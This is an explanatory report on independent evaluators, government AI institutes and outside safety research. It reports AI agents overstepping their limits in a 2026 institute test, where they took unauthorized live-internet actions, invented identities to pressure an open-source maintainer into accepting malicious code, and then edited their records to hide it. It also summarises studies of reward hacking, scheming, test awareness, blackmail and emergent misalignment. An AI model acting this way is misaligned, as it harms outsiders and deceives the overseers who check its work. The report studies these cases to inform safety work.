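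Evaluators' largest documented influence may be on the rules developers write for themselves. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a developer names dangerous abilities its models might acquire and says in advance what safeguards those abilities would require. If its safeguards fall short, it should stop scaling up.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks. California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish theirs.

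This influence went beyond correcting a single report. The policies gave companies a procedure for deciding which tests and safeguards a model needs, and Anthropic's policy led to the risk reports that METR now reviews. However, the companies can still rewrite their policies.

According to Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz (2026) discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic used that power in the third version of its policy to drop its pledge to halt. Calvin also objected that the company had added a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules for internal use of its models. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its own framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

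The changes weakened the part of the original proposal that would have constrained companies most. Developers still test for dangerous abilities and publish the results, which they might not have done so soon without METR.

### Whether an evaluation has ever stopped a release

No public evidence shows that a developer delayed or withheld a release because of an independent evaluator's findings.

The nearest case to an evaluator changing a developer's decision dates from May 2025. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model and its tests, that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version. Apollo, which studies deception by AI, gave this advice because it had found so much scheming. Anthropic released a later version. It said its own staff had already known of the main underlying problem and had since mitigated it, so Apollo's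 advice may have made no difference.

Companies do hold models back for reasons other than outside evaluations. In the reply that Mowshowitz published, Amodei listed the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model among the company's costly decisions, but he did not mention an outside evaluation as the cause. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of 2026.

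Evaluators may have influenced some releases privately or by deterrence. But developers have a strong reason to publicize a release that they delayed on outside advice, because doing so would show that they take evaluators seriously. The lack of a public example therefore suggests that such delays are rare.

### Credibility without power

Critics worry that evaluators make developers look accountable but can't hold them to account. In all five of its reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, even when it found the company's evidence poor. A company can cite that conclusion without mentioning the criticism. After the Hugging Face investigation, some critics complained that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for inviting outsiders. They wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the federal agency that investigates plane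 crashes.

Evaluators also have to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can ask for an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

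Evaluators accept part of this objection. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. GovAI wants continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns.

They reply that the public would know less without them. Only Anthropic's own staff would have known that its survey miscounted an answer, and readers of its August report would have had less reason to doubt its monitoring. METR discloses whether redactions affected its conclusions, so readers can tell when they are missing something important. Its access has also grown, from documents and interviews in October 2025 to employee-like access a year later. It might never have gained that access if it had refused to work under imperfect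 terms.

Evaluators can also tell people with legal power what to ask for. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Mowshowitz responded by backing a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

The reply is persuasive that METR has improved Anthropic's reports and exposed weak evidence. It is much less persuasive that METR has power over Anthropic's decisions about its models, which the company still makes itself. In October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and METR's own measurements show those abilities growing quickly. Nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that the risk from one of Anthropic's models was no longer low.

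## Government AI institutes as a base for safety work

Some people who want to make AI safer work for governments, because governments can pass laws that bind developers, while evaluators such as METR can only advise them. Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models, but neither can force a developer to hand one over. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI law, has had stronger powers since August 2026.

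### The case for working inside the state

Taxpayers fund a government institute, so it doesn't have to please donors or sell its tests to the companies it examines. It can also use secret information. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, argued that state evaluators are especially well placed to judge risks to national security because they can build such information into their tests. For example, knowing what real attackers have tried and where they failed makes it easier to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

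Developers also have more reason to cooperate with a government than with a nonprofit, because the government is a possible customer and may soon regulate them. As a result, AISI gets unusually deep access. Developers let it test their models with the filters against dangerous requests switched off, so it can see what the models can do.

People inside government can reach decision-makers more quickly than campaigners can. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. From the start, ministers also intended the institute to help prepare for regulation. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute's research would inform policy in Britain and abroad and provide technical tools for regulation.

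### How AISI works

Britain founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Earlier in 2023 the government had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that grew into the institute. That is slightly more than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in an average day in the third quarter of 2026. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and its early recruits included senior people from DeepMind and Oxford.

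AISI tests models both before and after release. In 2024 it described four main methods:

- Automated question sets measure what a model knows about a dangerous subject.
- In agent tests, a model works through a long task, such as breaking into a computer system to find a hidden piece of data.
- Experts spend time with a model and try to get dangerous help from it (red teaming).
- In uplift studies, people attempt a task with the model or with ordinary tools such as internet search, and researchers compare the results.

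The last two methods are slow, and developers usually allow little time before a release. AISI therefore planned to test in three tiers. It would start with automated tests, which take a week or two including checks and reporting. If these produced a worrying result, researchers would spend another week or two looking for better ways to draw out the model's abilities. Only a large jump in ability or a serious finding would lead to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several more weeks. AISI acknowledged that a quick test may miss a danger that a slower one would have found. It also thought the science was too young for any evaluator to certify that a model was safe.

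AISI wrote its tests in Inspect, software that it built for the purpose and released free in 2024. Inspect runs a model through a set of tasks, gives it tools such as internet access, and grades the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, and suggest that it could become the industry's standard. AISI released more of its research software in June 2026. Sharing software may be one of the easiest ways for AISI to gain influence, because a new evaluator anywhere can start testing models without first building the tools.

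The AI Security Institute also pays for outside research. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants from the Alignment Project, a fund that it said had reached £27 million with money from several partners. An earlier program awarded 20 researchers up to £200,000 each to study how society could withstand harm from AI.

### What its tests have found and changed

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across two years of testing. The institute's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but the safeguards were improving. Computer Weekly reported that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours over successive models.

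The models' abilities were growing quickly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in May 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Britain's AI minister repeated the figure to Parliament in September (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). In July, AISI found that recent models whose weights anyone can download matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A government that hopes to restrict dangerous abilities to a few trusted companies therefore has less time to prepare than it did a year ago.

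The best evidence that government testers have changed what developers do comes from their work on safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. It also said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these had led to changes. Anthropic reported the same month that one attack found by the government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than fix only that flaw.

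These fixed safeguards count as documented changes because the companies credited the testers with finding the flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. That total doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many the developers fixed. AISI also isn't responsible for all of the increase in the time needed to jailbreak models, since developers have their own reasons to strengthen safeguards.

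By 2026 the institute was also testing the monitoring systems that frontier companies use on their own agents. This work could affect internal models as well as public ones. In September AISI published a warning that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. These attacks insert malicious code into software that other people rely on.

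### The incident during AISI's own tests

AISI had reason to look for such attacks because a model in one of its tests had attempted one against real people two months earlier.

On the morning of July 28, 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They found that an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour, AISI had stopped every run of the test and isolated the machines. It disclosed the incident in August in its *Incident Report* (2026).

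The agents were supposed to attack a simulated computer network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet. Of the 19 actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took unauthorized action in 9 of its 43 runs, but that rate is hard to interpret because the runs affected one another. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

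In the worst case, an agent researched the open-source project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. However, it said several cases had come close to causing harm, and avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

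AISI contributed to the misbehavior by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' filters, and not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear solvable only by going beyond its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI had warning signs before the incident. In April, it reported that an agent confined to a sealed test environment had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. A week before the incident, it wrote that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. AISI, which itself publishes guidance on containing agents, admitted that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. Narayan thinks standard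 security measures and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and the similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It began building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, added checks that tasks can be solved as intended, and started searching past tests for similar behavior. It also planned a review by METR. AISI sells nothing and published an account of its own mistakes, so it is hard to believe that it was staging a publicity stunt. Some commentators suspected that the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products, according to Pinsent Masons.

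The institute then recreated the test in simulation to study why the agents had done it (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behavior in a test just because the model wrote that it thought the situation was fake.

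This research shows what an institute can do with deep access and no product to protect. That access also made the incident possible, because AISI was running some of the world's most capable hacking models with their filters off. Anyone who tests dangerous abilities takes on some of a developer's responsibility for containing them.

### CAISI and the power of the White House

The American institute began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and changed its purpose. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to CIO Dive, Lutnick said regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

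CAISI kept much of its technical work. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI but continue to evaluate safety and look for vulnerabilities. It became the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested. In 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

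CAISI's access to developers has grown under the Trump administration. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release testing and joint research, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The companies may supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and CAISI can also assess models after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

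The agreements are voluntary and don't allow CAISI to demand a model from a company that has not signed, block a release or fine anyone. The White House has been much more forceful. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)) that in July 2026 the administration began dictating which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. Developers had previously decided this themselves. The change came a month after the government had temporarily taken Anthropic's best models off the market. A White House official denied that it approves releases. In October, the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

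A safety researcher at CAISI may therefore influence major decisions by supplying the evidence for them. But the White House chooses whether to use that evidence and for what purpose. The current president or a new one could redirect the institute again within months.

### Seventeen days without access

AISI has also been exposed to American politics. On September 24, 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two new GPT-6 models, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partner countries, according to *White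 House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

The administration reversed its decision on or shortly before October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, AISI had gone 17 days without its usual access, longer than the first tier of its testing takes. The institute could therefore have missed the whole period when its findings might have affected a release.

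Britain had no legal means to object, and AISI depends on the developers' goodwill. Kelly also notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a new model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access, do more research on problems such as how to trace the actions of AI agents, and help British testing firms meet common standards. That would make the institute's position more secure but move it further from decisions about particular models.

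### The European AI Office

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate would be about $2 billion.

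The first big test of these powers may come soon. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report published on December 4. The investigations would follow the two companies' hacking incidents. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

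The companies may have a defense because the Act exempts some research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could punish companies for dangerous products but not for dangerous experiments, and the exemption could cover research prototypes like the one that contributed most to the attack on Hugging Face.

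| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it gets access | Developers agree to it | Developers agree to it | The law lets the Commission evaluate models |
| What it can do about a danger | Advise the developer and ministers | Advise the developer and the rest of the government | Restrict access to the market and impose fines |
| What could undermine it | Pressure from Washington on developers | A change in the president's priorities | A broad reading of the research exemption |

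For somebody choosing which of the three to work for, the AI Office offers the strongest formal powers, while AISI has the better public record of finding and explaining dangerous behavior. The Commission's powers are only a few months old, and a legal right to evaluate a model is of little use without people who know how to do it.

### Pay and secrecy

Hiring such people is difficult for any government. AISI pays less than private companies, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has still been very good at attracting technical talent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that access to talent and the companies' cooperation made AISI's work possible, and calls for both to be protected.

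Government testers also keep many of their results confidential. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because published details could help attackers. But AISI had been testing models for two years before it published its first analysis of trends. When a developer releases a model after a confidential test, the public usually can't tell whether the company followed the institute's advice. METR's reviews of Anthropic at least let readers see where METR and the company disagreed. Because a government can act on a secret finding, AISI loses less influence through secrecy than a nonprofit would, but the secrecy makes its influence harder to verify.

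### The British debate on making testing a legal duty

In its reply to an earlier parliamentary inquiry, the British government agreed that the most powerful models needed binding rules and promised to give AISI a basis in law, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By November 2026 it had neither made such rules nor given AISI a legal basis.

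The incidents of that summer revived the argument. In August, Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI doesn't give Britain enough protection. The institute can't compel a company to work with it, and if it finds a serious risk, it can only advise the developer to reduce that risk.

In October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then representatives of four developers and of AISI (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). Its November report listed ten gaps in British policy, including no legal power to obtain models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a deployment. The committee wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation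 does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a risk.

People who want a law disagree about AISI's role in it. The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* argues that this would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. Developers now show AISI weaknesses they might hide from an official who could fine them. A law could reduce this risk by requiring developers to submit their models to AISI while giving another body the power to punish them. The committee lists access to models and the power to stop a deployment as separate gaps, and Parliament could give these powers to separate bodies.

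A legal duty would still have limits. Most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledged. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers. If that rule had existed in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to refuse the White House's request or delay their British releases. They might well have chosen to delay, which would have protected British users from an untested model but left AISI with nothing to test.

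Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain will seek those principles during its 2027 G20 presidency. In the meantime, AISI, which was founded to test AI models, has no legal right to access them.

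## University and nonprofit research, and whether developers adopt it

AISI needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. But a researcher who finds a better way to train models can publish it, and any company can then use it without giving outsiders access to its models.

The case for university and nonprofit research is that developers adopt good safety techniques regardless of who invents them. Developers want models that do what customers ask and don't cause scandals, so they have reason to read outside research and copy what works. A published method can reach every developer, including those that would never invite METR to review them, whereas a company may keep its own discoveries secret. Researchers at universities and nonprofits can also choose problems that no company would profit from solving, and grants such as AISI's pay for some of this work.

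If the case for university and nonprofit research is right, a safety researcher gives up little by working there instead of at a frontier developer. Whether it is right depends on how often developers adopt what outsiders publish.

### Three steps from a paper to a released model

Adoption has three steps:

1. The developer cites the result in its own research.
2. It tests the result, by repeating the experiment or trying the method on its own models.
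3. It uses the method on a model that it releases.

Citing outside research takes little effort, and a company may do it only as a courtesy. Testing a result takes staff time and computing power, so it shows that the company took the result seriously. The research changes the models that people rely on only if the company uses it.

The best evidence for any of the steps is a document by the developer, such as a research paper or a risk report. Relying on these documents misses some adoption, because companies leave much of their research unpublished. Dates matter too, since a company may have worked out a similar method before the outside researchers published theirs.

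### A method that reached released models

Inoculation prompting is the clearest example of developers adopting this research. It addresses reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in training without doing the task, for example by writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. Developers can prevent this with better checks, but those can be difficult or expensive to build.

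In inoculation prompting, researchers keep the flawed training examples but add to the prompts an instruction to produce the bad behavior, such as hard-coding a solution so that the tests pass. After training they remove the instruction, and the model mostly stops cheating.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, explain why this may work. If a model already cheats when told to, training doesn't have to change the model to make it cheat, so the model is less likely to learn to cheat unasked. If that's right, the instructions that make the original model cheat most should work best, and the researchers generally found this, though the pattern was noisy. In one of the four settings they tried, every training example showed a math problem where the user's guess was correct. The model learned to solve the problems without learning to agree with users who were wrong.

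Tan, Woodruff and colleagues also discovered the technique at about the same time. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, they used it to stop models from picking up unwanted traits during fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. According to a forum post also called *Inoculation prompting*, the two groups learned of each other too late to merge their projects, so they agreed to share the name that Tan's group had proposed.

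Anthropic used the method within months. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the company wrote that it had used inoculation prompting in its "highest-risk settings" to manage reward hacking, and linked to the account by Wichers and colleagues. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic later used the method as a backup measure in training Claude Mythos Preview.

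Outsiders deserve only part of the credit for the method. Wichers and Ebtekar worked in Anthropic's fellowship program, and two of their co-authors were Anthropic employees. Other co-authors came from Redwood Research and a training program for alignment researchers. Anthropic would probably have had the method even if Tan's group had never published.

The method also has a serious weakness. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model behaved well by default, but a short instruction such as "You are evil" easily brought the bad behavior back. Africa and Holmes tried to fix this by replacing the English instruction with an invented word that users cannot type. They taught a model the word's meaning, used the word during training, and deleted it before deployment.

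Africa and Holmes tested this on three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. After an improved version of ordinary inoculation, typing the original instruction produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time in the tests that could show a difference. With the invented word, the rate was at most 8%. But the new method failed on flattery and harassment, and it hides bad behavior instead of removing it. An attacker with the weights could restore much of the behavior in one model and some of it in another. The paper was published in November 2026, so developers have hardly had time to respond.

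### Findings that developers tested

In 2025, Betley and colleagues, a group outside the AI companies, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It matters for safety because a developer could accidentally make a model broadly dangerous with a small amount of bad training data.

Within months, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI followed up with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which they credit Betley's group with the discovery and extend it to other kinds of data and training. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When someone asked the model for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

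OpenAI then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. According to *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), its researchers broke the model's internal activity into components and found one that became more active after the bad training. In ordinary text, this component responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Researchers could make a normal model misbehave by strengthening the component and improve a misaligned one by weakening it. They could also reverse the damage by training the model on just 120 examples of secure code.

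OpenAI has kept working on the subject, including in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. In 2026, its researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues asked whether good behavior spreads in the same way, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They devoted 5% of one stage of a model's training to realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model beat an otherwise similar one on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average. When all the added conversations were about health, the model still cheated less at coding.

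Betley's finding therefore led to research at OpenAI, but no adoption beyond testing is documented there. The company suggested monitoring the harmful component during training as an early warning, but didn't say it had started doing so. Anthropic's use of inoculation prompting may be another, indirect effect of the finding. In its risk report, Anthropic names the spread of misbehavior from reward hacking as the main way it could foresee its training producing dangerous goals.

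Apollo Research's joint study with OpenAI also reached the second step. The two organizations wanted to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims. They measured it by how often a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules before acting, the first of which banned covert actions and strategic deception.

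OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that, across 26 evaluations, covert actions fell after training from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Different researchers built the tests independently of the training, so the models had not simply memorized the right answers. But on conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI suspected that part of the improvement came from models recognizing the tests, since the training made them more likely to reason about being evaluated.

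OpenAI did most of the model training, while Apollo led the evaluations and analysis and built training environments. OpenAI called the training an early method and did not say that it had used it on a released model. Apollo's tests have had more lasting use. Jagadeesh and colleagues used tests from the joint study to judge their own method in 2026, and Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists evaluations of OpenAI models from GPT-4o in 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Apollo may have had more influence on how OpenAI measures scheming than on how it prevents it.

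### Ideas that companies reached on their own

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about hazardous biology from a model's training data makes it harder to get dangerous information from the model. The researchers came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford.

Their filter works in two stages because examining hundreds of millions of documents closely would take too much computation. A simple program first searches for words on a list of suspicious terms. More than 91% of the documents contain too few of these words to need further review. A small language model then screens the rest to determine which to remove. The whole process took less than 1% as much computation as training the main model.

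O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text), which was more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but filtering didn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone put in its prompt.

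O'Brien and colleagues note that several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had also mentioned filtering their data at about the same time. None had explained exactly what it removed or how it had checked that the filter worked. The companies may well have used filtering on released models, but the timing gives no reason to credit the outside researchers for it. The researchers' main contribution was to publish the details of their filtering, which developers of open-weight models can copy and other researchers can check.

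Companies and outsiders also came to share the idea that models learn how to behave partly from what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding documents about good behavior reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

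Anthropic had already acted on a similar idea. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Claude on documents about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow and on fictional stories about admirable AI. In an experiment using a fictional scenario, this training reduced how often a model blackmailed an engineer from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has applied the paper's techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025, two months before Tice and colleagues published their results.

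Outside research can still be valuable when a company finds a result first. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may depend on undocumented details of Anthropic's systems. Tice and colleagues found a similar effect in models trained outside Anthropic and released the models and data, which gives other developers more reason to expect the idea to work for them.

### Safeguards that developers had little reason to use

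Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, are a more disappointing case. The method trains a model so that harmful text produces scrambled internal activity, while ordinary text produces the same activity as before. If it works, the model can't produce a coherent answer on a forbidden subject, even when a jailbreak prompt keeps it from refusing.

When O'Brien and colleagues put the answers to hazardous biology questions in a model's prompt, circuit breakers kept the model from using them, which filtering could not do. But no frontier developer appears to have announced using circuit breakers in a released model.

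One likely reason is that companies that keep their weights secret have little need for circuit breakers. They can check what users type and what the model answers, and attackers can't retrain the model to remove its defenses. Developers of open-weight models need built-in safeguards much more, because they lose control of a model once people download it. But people who download a model can also retrain it, and circuit breakers are weak against retraining. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid them.

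Another technique, TAR, is meant to survive retraining. It simulates attacks during training and teaches the model to resist them. O'Brien and colleagues were trying to protect open-weight models, so they were natural candidates to use TAR, but they left it out of even their comparison. It needed a lot of computation and was hard to run reliably. Earlier tests had also found that it often failed to stop attacks, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. A commercial developer would have even less reason to accept those losses.

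### What predicts adoption

The table compares the six main cases. The second column gives the furthest step that public evidence ties to the outside work.

| Outside result | Furthest step | Did company staff take part? | What it asks of a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Use, by Anthropic | Yes, in one of two groups | Changing some training prompts |
| Emergent misalignment | Testing, by OpenAI | No | Checking training data and its effects |
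| Training against scheming | Testing, by OpenAI | Yes | Extra training and new test environments |
| Filtering dangerous knowledge | None, though companies filter data | No | Less than 1% more computation |
| Stories about well-behaved AI | None, since Anthropic acted first | No | Generating and training on extra documents |
| Circuit breakers | None found | No | Extra training that others can undo |

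Developers seem much more likely to adopt a method if it takes little effort or compute and doesn't make models much worse. Inoculation prompting requires little more than adding a sentence to a prompt, and it didn't substantially reduce what the models learned. TAR took a lot of compute and made models worse.

A method's commercial value probably matters as much. Customers don't want a coding model that fakes its test results, so Anthropic had a business reason as well as a safety reason to prevent reward hacking. OpenAI wrote that the most common deception in its deployed models was simple, such as claiming to have finished a task when they hadn't. A method that reduces this kind of deception also improves the product. But a company that keeps its weights secret earns no revenue from making a model resist retraining by strangers.

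Company staff co-authored the research behind both methods that developers tested or used. Staff can try an outsider's idea on the company's own models and explain it to the people who train those models. But joint authorship is partly a sign that the company was already interested, so an outsider can't assume that recruiting a co-author would have the same effect.

Developers can also trust a result more easily if other researchers have reproduced it. OpenAI noted that Betley's work had inspired a lot of research and pointed readers to a set of open-weight models for studying the problem. Attempts at reproduction can also show that a result doesn't hold in a different setting. O'Brien and colleagues tried to build on a small, successful experiment by Anthropic, in which training on false documents had changed a model's beliefs. They hoped that training their models on false information about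 biology would make them harder to retrain, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

Six cases are too few to show how much each factor contributes. Choosing research projects by their chance of adoption can also lead outsiders to work with little counterfactual effect, because company researchers are likely to look for inexpensive, commercially useful methods themselves. Among these cases, two groups found inoculation prompting independently, and companies were already filtering data and writing stories about good AI when outsiders published on those ideas.

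Betley's discovery did better by this standard. OpenAI had no obvious product reason to train GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and then ask it about unrelated subjects. Once outsiders had shown the result, the company could see why it mattered and cheaply repeat the experiment. Outsiders may have the most influence when they find a problem that companies weren't looking for and make it easy to confirm.

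### Whether stronger models make outside research obsolete

Companies can study models that outsiders never see. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company intended only for internal use. If such a model misbehaves in a new way, a university researcher may not know the problem exists.

Outsiders also have far less computing power. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations by a standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. That is less than 1/4,000 of the threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53. A safeguard that works at that scale may fail on a much larger model or be unnecessary there.

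Some questions also require access to training. According to OpenAI, copies of several frontier models saved during training have reasoned about what their grader will reward without any special prompting. A model that does this may behave well only because it expects someone to check. Apollo Research found in July 2026 that reinforcement learning in production, where developers reward a model for its results, makes models more inclined to seek reward in this way. A researcher who can use only finished models would struggle to tell when the tendency appeared or which part of training caused it.

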